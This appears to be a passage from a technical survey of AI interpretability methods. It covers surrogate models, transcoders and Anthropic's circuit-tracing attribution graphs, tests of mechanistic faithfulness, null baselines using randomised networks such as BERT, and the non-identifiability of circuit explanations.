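The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using surrogates to justify high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, and instead use models that are themselves interpretable. She pointed out that a surrogate can't agree with the original model everywhere, or the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees in 90% of cases, its explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person usually can't tell.

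Even when a surrogate's outputs match the model's, it may use different features from the model. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A surrogate could match its predictions by using race, and people would then wrongly conclude that the model uses race too.

Rudin also disputed the idea that accurate models must be complex. For tabular data with meaningful columns, she argued, there is often little difference in accuracy between complex models and well-designed simple ones. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending and whose formula is secret. Three short rules based on age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. She expects such cases to be common, because when many models fit the data almost equally well, at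 least one is likely to be simple.

The sources above give mixed evidence on whether interpretable models are less accurate. The networks in Craven and Shavlik's tests were 3 to 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the C4.5 trees, so the simple model produced by a standard program was not good enough. But on heart disease the TREPAN tree recovered most of the difference, and a hospital could have used that tree to make the predictions. Its fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, because the tree would be the actual model. Koh and colleagues' concept bottlenecks similarly lost no accuracy on knee X-rays but several percentage points on birds.

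Three years before Rudin's article, Ribeiro and colleagues had given another reason for surrogates, arguing that even a model with a simple form can be unreadable. Nobody can take in a linear model with thousands of relevant words, but LIME can reduce it to the ten that matter most for one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted engineers to be free to choose any model and still explain it.

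Rudin's objection is also weaker when a surrogate is used to find errors rather than to justify decisions. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" was a real flaw, and anyone could confirm it without assuming that LIME was right about the other words. An auditor who examines another company's system can't replace it with a simpler one. Rudin responded by proposing a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

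## Can a substitute for the model's internal parts show how it computes?

A surrogate fitted only to inputs and outputs can't reveal the steps between them. Researchers with access to a network's activations can instead imitate each of its internal components with a simpler model that is easier to read, then study how these models work together.

Most of this work concerns language models, which alternate between two kinds of component. Attention layers copy information from earlier words to later ones. Feed-forward blocks, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), process the activations for each word separately. The toy network is a tiny MLP. Each component adds its output to a running total for each word, called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

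### From rebuilding activations to predicting them

A sparse autoencoder can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not how the MLP turns one into the other. Researchers can measure how much a feature before the MLP affects a feature after it for one input, but the effect may differ for another input because different neurons in the MLP are active.

A transcoder imitates the MLP itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use the same encoder and decoder formulas as for a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder turns the MLP's input x into feature activations z1, z2, … and then into an output ŷ, but training minimises

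‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + …)

so the target is the MLP's output instead of x. Each feature has an encoder direction (its row of the encoder weights W), which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction d, which it adds to the output.

With a transcoder for every MLP, the direct effect of feature i on feature j in a later layer, for the same word, is

zi × (di · ej)

where ej is the encoder direction of feature j. Only zi depends on the input. The part in brackets is a fixed number that researchers can calculate without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to work out which word fragments would most strongly activate a feature in the first MLP of GPT-2. The top ones included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames.

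Transcoder features are about as readable as those of sparse autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 of each without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on an artificial model whose true features are known. Transcoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the directions the MLP writes, compared with 0.47 for sparse autoencoder features. According to the paper, autoencoders score lower because they can rebuild activations from directions that are merely convenient, whereas transcoders have to reproduce what the MLP does.

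But a transcoder only has to reproduce this on its training inputs. Suppose we train one to predict the toy network's output from inputs with x1 ≥ |x2|. The network uses two neurons, but a single feature, ReLU(2·x1), predicts its output perfectly on these inputs, and a penalty on the number of active features would favour using just that feature. At (0, 3), which is outside the training inputs, this transcoder outputs 0 while the network outputs 3.

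### The replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a cross-layer transcoder at the AI company Anthropic. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + D(2→ℓ)·a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

where a(k) lists the activations of the features in layer k, and D(k→ℓ) contains the directions those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers plus the penalty

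λ × sum over all features of tanh(c · ‖Di‖ · ai)

Here ‖Di‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the decoder directions of feature i. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so with a large c the penalty roughly counts the active features.

The cross-layer design shortens explanations because language models often repeat or amplify the same information in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in layer 1.

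Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs, while the attention layers run as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model with up to 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per word. To exclude easy cases, they used only texts whose next word the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next word matched the original's about 50% of the time. The match rate isn't higher partly because errors build up, as each layer receives activations distorted by earlier errors.

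### Why an exact match proves little

To explain how a model processes a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier one, and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations at their values from the original run. They then add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference between the real output and the prediction. The local replacement model then has exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt.

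The match would be just as exact with a useless transcoder because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss. Suppose a transcoder for the toy network predicts 5·x2. At (2, 1) it predicts 5 and the error term is −1, so the total is 4, the same as the network's output. But if x1 rises to 3, the network's output rises to 6 while the local replacement stays at 4, because the transcoder ignores x1 and the error term is a constant.

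A more informative test is whether the two models respond the same way to a change in their activations. Ameisen and colleagues call this mechanistic faithfulness.

### Attribution graphs

With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input in the local replacement model is a plain sum of contributions. Researchers can therefore draw the calculation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next words. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

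A(s→t) = as × w(s→t)

where as is the activation of s, and w is how much one unit of it adds to the input of t over all direct routes, including those through the fixed attention patterns. For example, if s has an activation of 2 and reaches t by two routes that add 0.5 and 0.25 per unit, then w is 0.75 and the edge weight is 1.5. The edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

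Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It ignores the edges' signs and converts the edges arriving at each node into shares of that node's input. To measure a node's influence on the output, it multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the output and adds up the results. For example, if feature A supplies half of feature B's input, and B supplies 40% of the output's input, that path adds 0.2 to A's influence. The algorithm then keeps the most influential nodes. The default settings typically reduce the number of nodes tenfold and lower the amount of behaviour explained by only 20%.

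The next table shows this trade-off for an acronym prompt. Graph completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding error terms. Influential nodes get more weight. This measure differs from the completeness of a set of concepts.

| Share of influence to keep | Graph completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
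| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

In one of the main examples in *Circuit Tracing*, the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The researchers first grouped similar features by hand. For instance, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but here it only matters that the word starts with D. The simplified graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's initial in the right position, such as "say _A", then to "say DAG" and the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where attention goes, which the graph can't show.

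### Testing the graph on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusion drawn from it about the original model is a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested such hypotheses by running the original model with a group of features set to the negative of their usual values and attention patterns fixed. Suppressing a word's group weakened the features for its first letter. The "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected from the graph.

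They also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, calculates 36 + 59. The graph of this calculation has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The model therefore seems to use these pathways, but their labels don't fully describe what they do.

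These experiments are easier to pass than they look. With attention held constant, one feature's direct effect on another is a fixed calculation, so suppressing the earlier feature will almost certainly change the later one as predicted. Only effects that pass through the later feature to other features and the output really test the graph. The researchers also often had to change features by more than their natural range, and they usually reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect.

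Their systematic tests are less favourable. For 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change in the local replacement and the original model. The cosine similarity between the results was about 0.8 after one layer and fell with each further layer. The largest transcoders, which reconstruct activations best, were slightly less faithful. The graphs are therefore most reliable for interactions between nearby layers, but explaining a whole behaviour usually requires a longer chain.

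### What the graph leaves out

Fixing the attention patterns leaves a large part of what a language model does out of the graph. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" raised the score for "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

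Error terms hide other parts of the computation because the graph doesn't show what produces these terms. When Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled spelling, the researchers couldn't trace why, because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. The graph also omits inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, and it may answer a question only because those features are inactive.

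Later work has begun to fill the gap in attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds these interactions to the graphs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with sparse units too. In a two-layer model, this revealed the mechanism behind predictions like "Sally".

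*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 so that each word attends to fewer others. Covering 90% of an average edge then takes about one-sixteenth as many word pairs as in the ordinary model. The explanation is simpler, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original. The problem remains open, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) still describes a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular word.

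### Memorising what the model computes

Chris Olah, a co-author of *Circuit Tracing*, constructed a case in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. The model in Olah (2025), *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, outputs the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

yi = ReLU(xi) + ReLU(−xi)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in 5% of the training data. A transcoder trained on this data learned a feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p.

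The sparsity penalty favours memorising p, which takes only one active feature, over the correct solution, which needs three, one for each 1 in p. The original model doesn't treat p differently from any other input, so the feature that memorises p reflects the transcoder's training data. In a real language model, such a feature would be hard to tell from a faithful one, because language models do memorise some texts.

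Olah proposes comparing Jacobians as a partial remedy. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which show how fast each output changes with each input. For example, a memorising feature could add ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) to each of the first three outputs. This gives the correct value of 1 at p, but the wrong slopes.

| First output, near p | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Slope for x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
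| Memorising feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Jacobian matching adds to the training loss the sum of the squared differences between the two tables:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

In this example, each of the three outputs has two wrong slopes, so the sum is 6. The full tables require too much computation for a large model, so Olah estimates the difference with random vectors. In his toy model, the extra term removed the memorising feature but left some of the other features slightly inaccurate.

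Olah calls the work very preliminary and notes that a transcoder can get around the penalty, because a feature with large weights that is barely active contributes a large slope but adds little to the penalty. A perfect match may also be the wrong aim, because under superposition the original model's slopes contain interference that a good explanation should leave out. Matching is also limited to the training inputs. When x1 > |x2|, the toy network and the transcoder ReLU(2·x1) have the same slopes, 2 and 0, so Jacobian matching on those inputs wouldn't reveal that they differ at (0, 3).

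### Turning several steps into one

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. Ameisen and colleagues recognised this risk in the Copenhagen example, where the graph from separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a model that computes a logical formula and whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same results.

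The toy network illustrates why training can favour this. Suppose a second MLP with a single neuron does the final addition:

b = ReLU(a1 + a2)

A faithful transcoder has features for a1 and a2 in layer 1, and one for b in layer 2. But a1 and a2 are never negative, so b always equals a1 + a2. The features for a1 and a2 can write the second MLP's output directly, so the transcoder doesn't need a feature in layer 2. The table compares the penalties at (2, 1), where a1 = 3, a2 = 1 and b = 4.

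| Transcoder | Active features | Penalty for small c, divided by λ·c |
|---|---|---|
| With the intermediate step | 3 | 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 |
| Without it | 2 | 3·√2 + 1·√2 ≈ 5.7 |

The shortcut has a smaller penalty because the penalty uses the length of the joined decoder vector. Writing to a second layer with equal strength multiplies that length by √2 instead of 2. Penalising the two layers separately would raise the shortcut's penalty to 8 and remove its advantage, but in an informal trial on a real language model, this change made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers.

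The shortcut gives the right output for every possible input. Its predictions differ from the model's behavior only if a researcher erases what the first MLP wrote before the second one reads it. The real b then falls from 4 to 0, while the shortcut still predicts 4. Some researchers replied that they would worry only if a shortcut made wrong predictions for unfamiliar inputs. That is reasonable for predicting outputs, but this shortcut would give the wrong answer to someone who wants to know whether the model works out an intermediate result before answering.

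The evidence from real language models is weaker. The paper reports that cross-layer and separate transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different mechanisms for the same behaviour. For a common software licence, one graph suggested that the model uses general grammar, while the other suggested that it recalls the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the disagreement doesn't show which graph is wrong.

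### Replications and newer designs

Other groups have reproduced the basic method, including Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the given one and suppress those before it. Using the cross-layer transcoder, Goodfire found relevant features without the earlier study's elaborate experiments, but the mechanism looked less tidy. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, and another affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. Goodfire selected the features using a single prompt, which may account for some of the differences.

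*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports a graph completeness of 0.95 and a replacement score of 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness, since a path through the wrong features counts as much as one through the right ones. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score. Its graph had more paths because it had 452 active features per word, compared with 360 for the design with the best score.

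Tests without error terms are stricter. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applies the method to an image model. Replacing the late layers left accuracy close to the original level, but replacing all layers at every position in the image reduced it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adds a training penalty for differences in the final predictions, including those that appear when activations from one model pass through the remaining layers of the other.

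### Neurons in disguise

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did far better than the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) also kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, but added a small correction to the output using a trained linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this method's next-word predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, although its MLP outputs were less accurate. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's behaviour.

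They also found that many transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, with similar encoder and decoder directions. In late layers, these copies accounted for over half of all feature activations. The table shows how closely the transcoder's Jacobian matched the MLP's in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Features included | Similarity of the Jacobians |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
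| Only copies of neurons | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

The other features also varied more between training runs. In a transcoder with about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in a second run, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation.

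Transcoders find some things that neurons miss. For 75.6% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", transcoder features separated a meaning that three polysemantic neurons had mixed with others. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such concepts separately. They measured slopes, not responses to interventions, and if Olah is right about superposition, even a good transcoder would score below 1. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is therefore more informative than either value alone, and it is evidence against the features that only the transcoder has.

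## How can a real finding be told from an artefact of the method?

When a transcoder learns a feature that matches no neuron, the feature may reflect the model or only how the transcoder was trained. Similar doubts apply to every other method described so far. One way to check is to run the method on a system where there is nothing to find.

In 2009, neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

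### A network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with the language model BERT. The researchers set all of BERT's weights to random values, so the weights held nothing learned from language, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and found the principal components, the directions along which these averages vary most. They tested whether each component correlated with the review's sentiment (positive or negative). Several correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training data better than chance.

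The correlations come from running so many tests. Among 1,000 components unrelated to sentiment, about 50 would pass the threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it to p < 0.00005. The researchers left the correction out to imitate the original study, and they don't expect the correlations to survive it.

The probe's accuracy is probably not luck, so no such correction can explain it. As with the sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers, the activations still reflect which words a sentence contains, and words like "awful" are often enough to predict the sentiment. The activations do contain this information, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the probe that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

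### How to run a null test

To detect this kind of error, a researcher can compare the trained network with a null baseline, a system known to lack the claimed structure. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Build B null networks, for example by randomising the weights B times.
3. Run the whole method on each null network, including any search for the best layer or settings.
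4. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 null networks score at least as high as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts treats the trained network as one more draw, which keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of null networks, B. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.048 for 20 null networks and 0.0099 for 100. Twenty are enough for a single test at the 0.05 level, but a researcher who tests 12 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of 0.05/12 or less, which requires at least 239 null networks.

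The researchers ran this test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was reliably better than the random networks. BERT may still encode sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers reliably beat the random networks. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is already available from the words themselves.

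The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. A linear probe on the word vectors alone had an R² of about 0.45. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the advantage was about 25 standard deviations, so it was certainly not due to chance. But much of the information the probe uses is already in the word vectors, and the p-value doesn't show this.

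The choice of null baseline determines what the test can establish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several, including those in the table.

| Null baseline | What it means if the trained network scores higher |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The finding depends on training |
| Word vectors kept, later layers random | The trained layers add something to the word vectors |
| Labels shuffled | The activations carry information about these labels |
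| Activations randomly rotated | The finding depends on individual neurons |
| Partly trained network | Later training strengthened the structure |

The wrong baseline can make a test useless. Shuffling the sentiment labels would reduce a probe's accuracy to chance even on a BERT with random weights, so a result could pass this test even if the model had learned nothing. Randomly rotating the activations doesn't change what a linear probe can find, so every linear probe would fail that test. But a rotation is a good baseline for claims about single neurons, and Bau and colleagues used one when they compared AlexNet's neurons with random directions.

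Most of these tests take little compute because they don't require retraining the network. Rotating activations or shuffling labels requires only activations the researcher has already recorded, although the explanation method has to run again each time.

### Explanations as answers to questions

A null test can rule out some artefacts, but it doesn't establish what a finding is evidence for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore gives its view of explanations as surrogates a precise form. A researcher makes three choices: a set of questions about the network with a weight for each (μ), the explanations allowed (E), and a measure of error (D). The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

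L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Suppose each question is what the toy network outputs for one of the four inputs in the first section, the questions are weighted equally, and D is the squared error. The formula 2·x1 is exact for three inputs and off by 3 for (0, 3), so its risk is 9/4 = 2.25.

The scheme also covers causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher matches each intermediate variable of the algorithm with a part of activation space, replaces that part's value with the one from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It equals 1 minus the risk if all replacements have equal weight and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1.

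The next table compares several methods. The rows for LIME and sparse autoencoders are not from the paper but apply its scheme to them.

| Method | Questions | Explanations allowed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Which label belongs to these activations? | Linear functions of the activations | Classification error |
| Circuit | What does the network output for this input? | Parts of the network, with the rest switched off | Difference between the outputs |
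| Causal abstraction | What is the output after a replacement from another run? | Ways of matching an algorithm's variables to activations | Share of wrong predictions |
| LIME | What is the output for variants of this input, with more weight on close ones? | Linear models with at most K features | Squared error |
| Sparse autoencoder | What are the layer's activations for this input? | Sums of a few learned directions | Squared distance |

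The question each method answers limits what its results can support. For example, the question for sparse autoencoders isn't about the network's output, so a low reconstruction error can't show that the network uses the learned features.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four causes of the unreliable explanations that researchers often call "fragile". Each cause needs a different remedy. One is estimation error, which comes from limited data, random seeds, arbitrary settings or uncorrected statistical tests. The correlations found in BERT with random weights are an example. Repeated runs and larger samples can reveal or reduce this error.

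Misspecification means that even the best explanation the method allows is poor. For instance, if x1 is always 0, the toy network outputs the absolute value of x2. For values of x2 spread evenly from −3 to 3, the best linear formula is the constant 1.5, which accounts for none of the variation. More data wouldn't improve the fit, but allowing a formula with a bend would. The paper recommends reporting the remaining risk so that readers can recognise such cases.

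A measure doesn't match a claim when a researcher measures one thing and reports another. For example, a researcher might cite the toy network's perfect probe for x2 as evidence that the output depends on x2.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations are equally good answers to the questions. The researchers consider it the deepest of these problems because better estimates don't remove it. They attribute the result of their demonstration with random BERT to estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed, so it isn't evidence for this view.

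### When the questions can't decide

An interpretability task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest risk, apart from differences that the researcher has decided to ignore. Suppose we ask only about the toy network's outputs for inputs with x1 ≥ |x2|. The formula 2·x1 and the full network agree on all of them, so both have a risk of 0, and testing more such inputs wouldn't change this. But for the input (1, 2), the formula gives 2, while the network's activations are (3, 0) and its output is 3.

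Some explanations match a network's output for every possible input without describing how the network computes it. The toy network's output always equals the largest of 0, 2·x1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, but this formula can be calculated without ReLU neurons. Only an intervention on the neurons can distinguish the formula from the network, which is why tests of mechanistic faithfulness use interventions.

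Even interventions may not be enough if a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. The researchers illustrate this with a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B. The network outputs 1 if at least one of these neurons is 1. To test a circuit, the researchers switch off every neuron outside it. The table shows what each circuit predicts.

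| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits give the correct output in normal runs. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both neurons, the only one that fully describes the network, and leaves a tie between the other two. Setting one neuron at a time to 1 identifies the circuit with both neurons.

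As long as some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. But in this example the researchers knew which interventions to try. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only for certain inputs, and finding the right interventions is an open problem. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one arbitrarily.

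### One small network, 45,543 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network and checking the output, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 such interpretations per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

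Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they started from the algorithm. They took two ways of calculating XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. In another of their XOR networks, four formulas fitted perfectly. Two of them, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", can use the same two neurons with the meanings of high and low activation swapped, so they differ in little more than notation. But each formula also fitted with a different neuron in one of the two roles, which is a real disagreement about where the calculation takes place.

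Larger networks had more explanations. As the size of each hidden layer rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Networks that have to do more may therefore have fewer possible explanations.

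The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Those layers contain only a handful of neurons, so this is weak evidence about large models.

Later work on pretrained language models is more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters also contain several circuits for the same task. It found that these circuits do the same thing despite their different structures, so the choice between them may not matter much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that different but defensible analysis choices produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative sufficient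 groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Non-identifiability therefore seems to vary from case to case, and researchers may have to measure it for each one.

### Any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction depends on how freely a researcher may match an algorithm's variables to activations. The usual method, DAS, allows only a rotation of the activations before swapping them between runs. This assumes that the network represents the variables linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

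Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, like texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
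- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because an unrestricted function can act as a lookup table. Since each input has its own activation vector, the function can identify the inputs involved in a swap and output new activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The match with the algorithm then comes from the function, although the researcher attributes it to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

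They also tested whether training can find such functions in practice. In one task, the input is two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In a small trained network, linear functions matched this algorithm much better in the first layer than in the third, which might suggest that the relevant variables are in the earlier layers. With flexible non-linear functions, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it still exceeded 80% in a network with random weights.

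In the language task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines whether the giver was named first or second, and then chooses the other person. Of the Pythia models tested, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned this task. Yet the non-linear functions reached 100% IIA even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The problem therefore also occurs in practice in models that the theorem doesn't cover.

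Other results suggest ways to detect the problem. When the test texts used names that hadn't appeared in training, the non-linear functions failed to generalise and IIA was low. Linear functions came close to a perfect IIA only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their scores rose as the model improved at the task. The non-linear functions also failed to match a third algorithm, which copies the first item and then calculates the answer from it. IIA stayed around 50%, probably because the functions were not flexible enough. Training may therefore fail to find a perfect match even when one exists.

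Sutter and colleagues argue that linear functions may miss variables that a network represents non-linearly, while flexible functions can find variables that aren't there, and that no accepted rule determines how much flexibility is right. They recommend linear functions if there is reason to expect linear representations, and otherwise an explicit trade-off between flexibility and accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of researchers finding a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, which makes the restriction to linear functions seem less of a drawback.

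*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear functions can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were less prone to this than more flexible linear functions, but they failed on tasks that needed more flexibility. Researchers who use causal abstraction should therefore test the same kind of function on random networks and on new kinds of input, rather than rely on a high IIA alone.

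### Objections

Better methods won't fix all of these failures, though some researchers may see them as defects of particular methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. Recognising them as such would make it easier to apply them everywhere. α-TCAV fits this description because it improves on TCAV by handling sampling noise better. But better methods can't make up for missing questions. For example, no improvement in curve fitting would distinguish 2·x1 from the toy network if every input had x1 ≥ |x2|.

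Realists object that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not current evidence reveals it. The researchers don't dispute this, but answer that anyone who wants to discover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters even more to a realist. Méloux and colleagues are less sure that identifiability is always achievable. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

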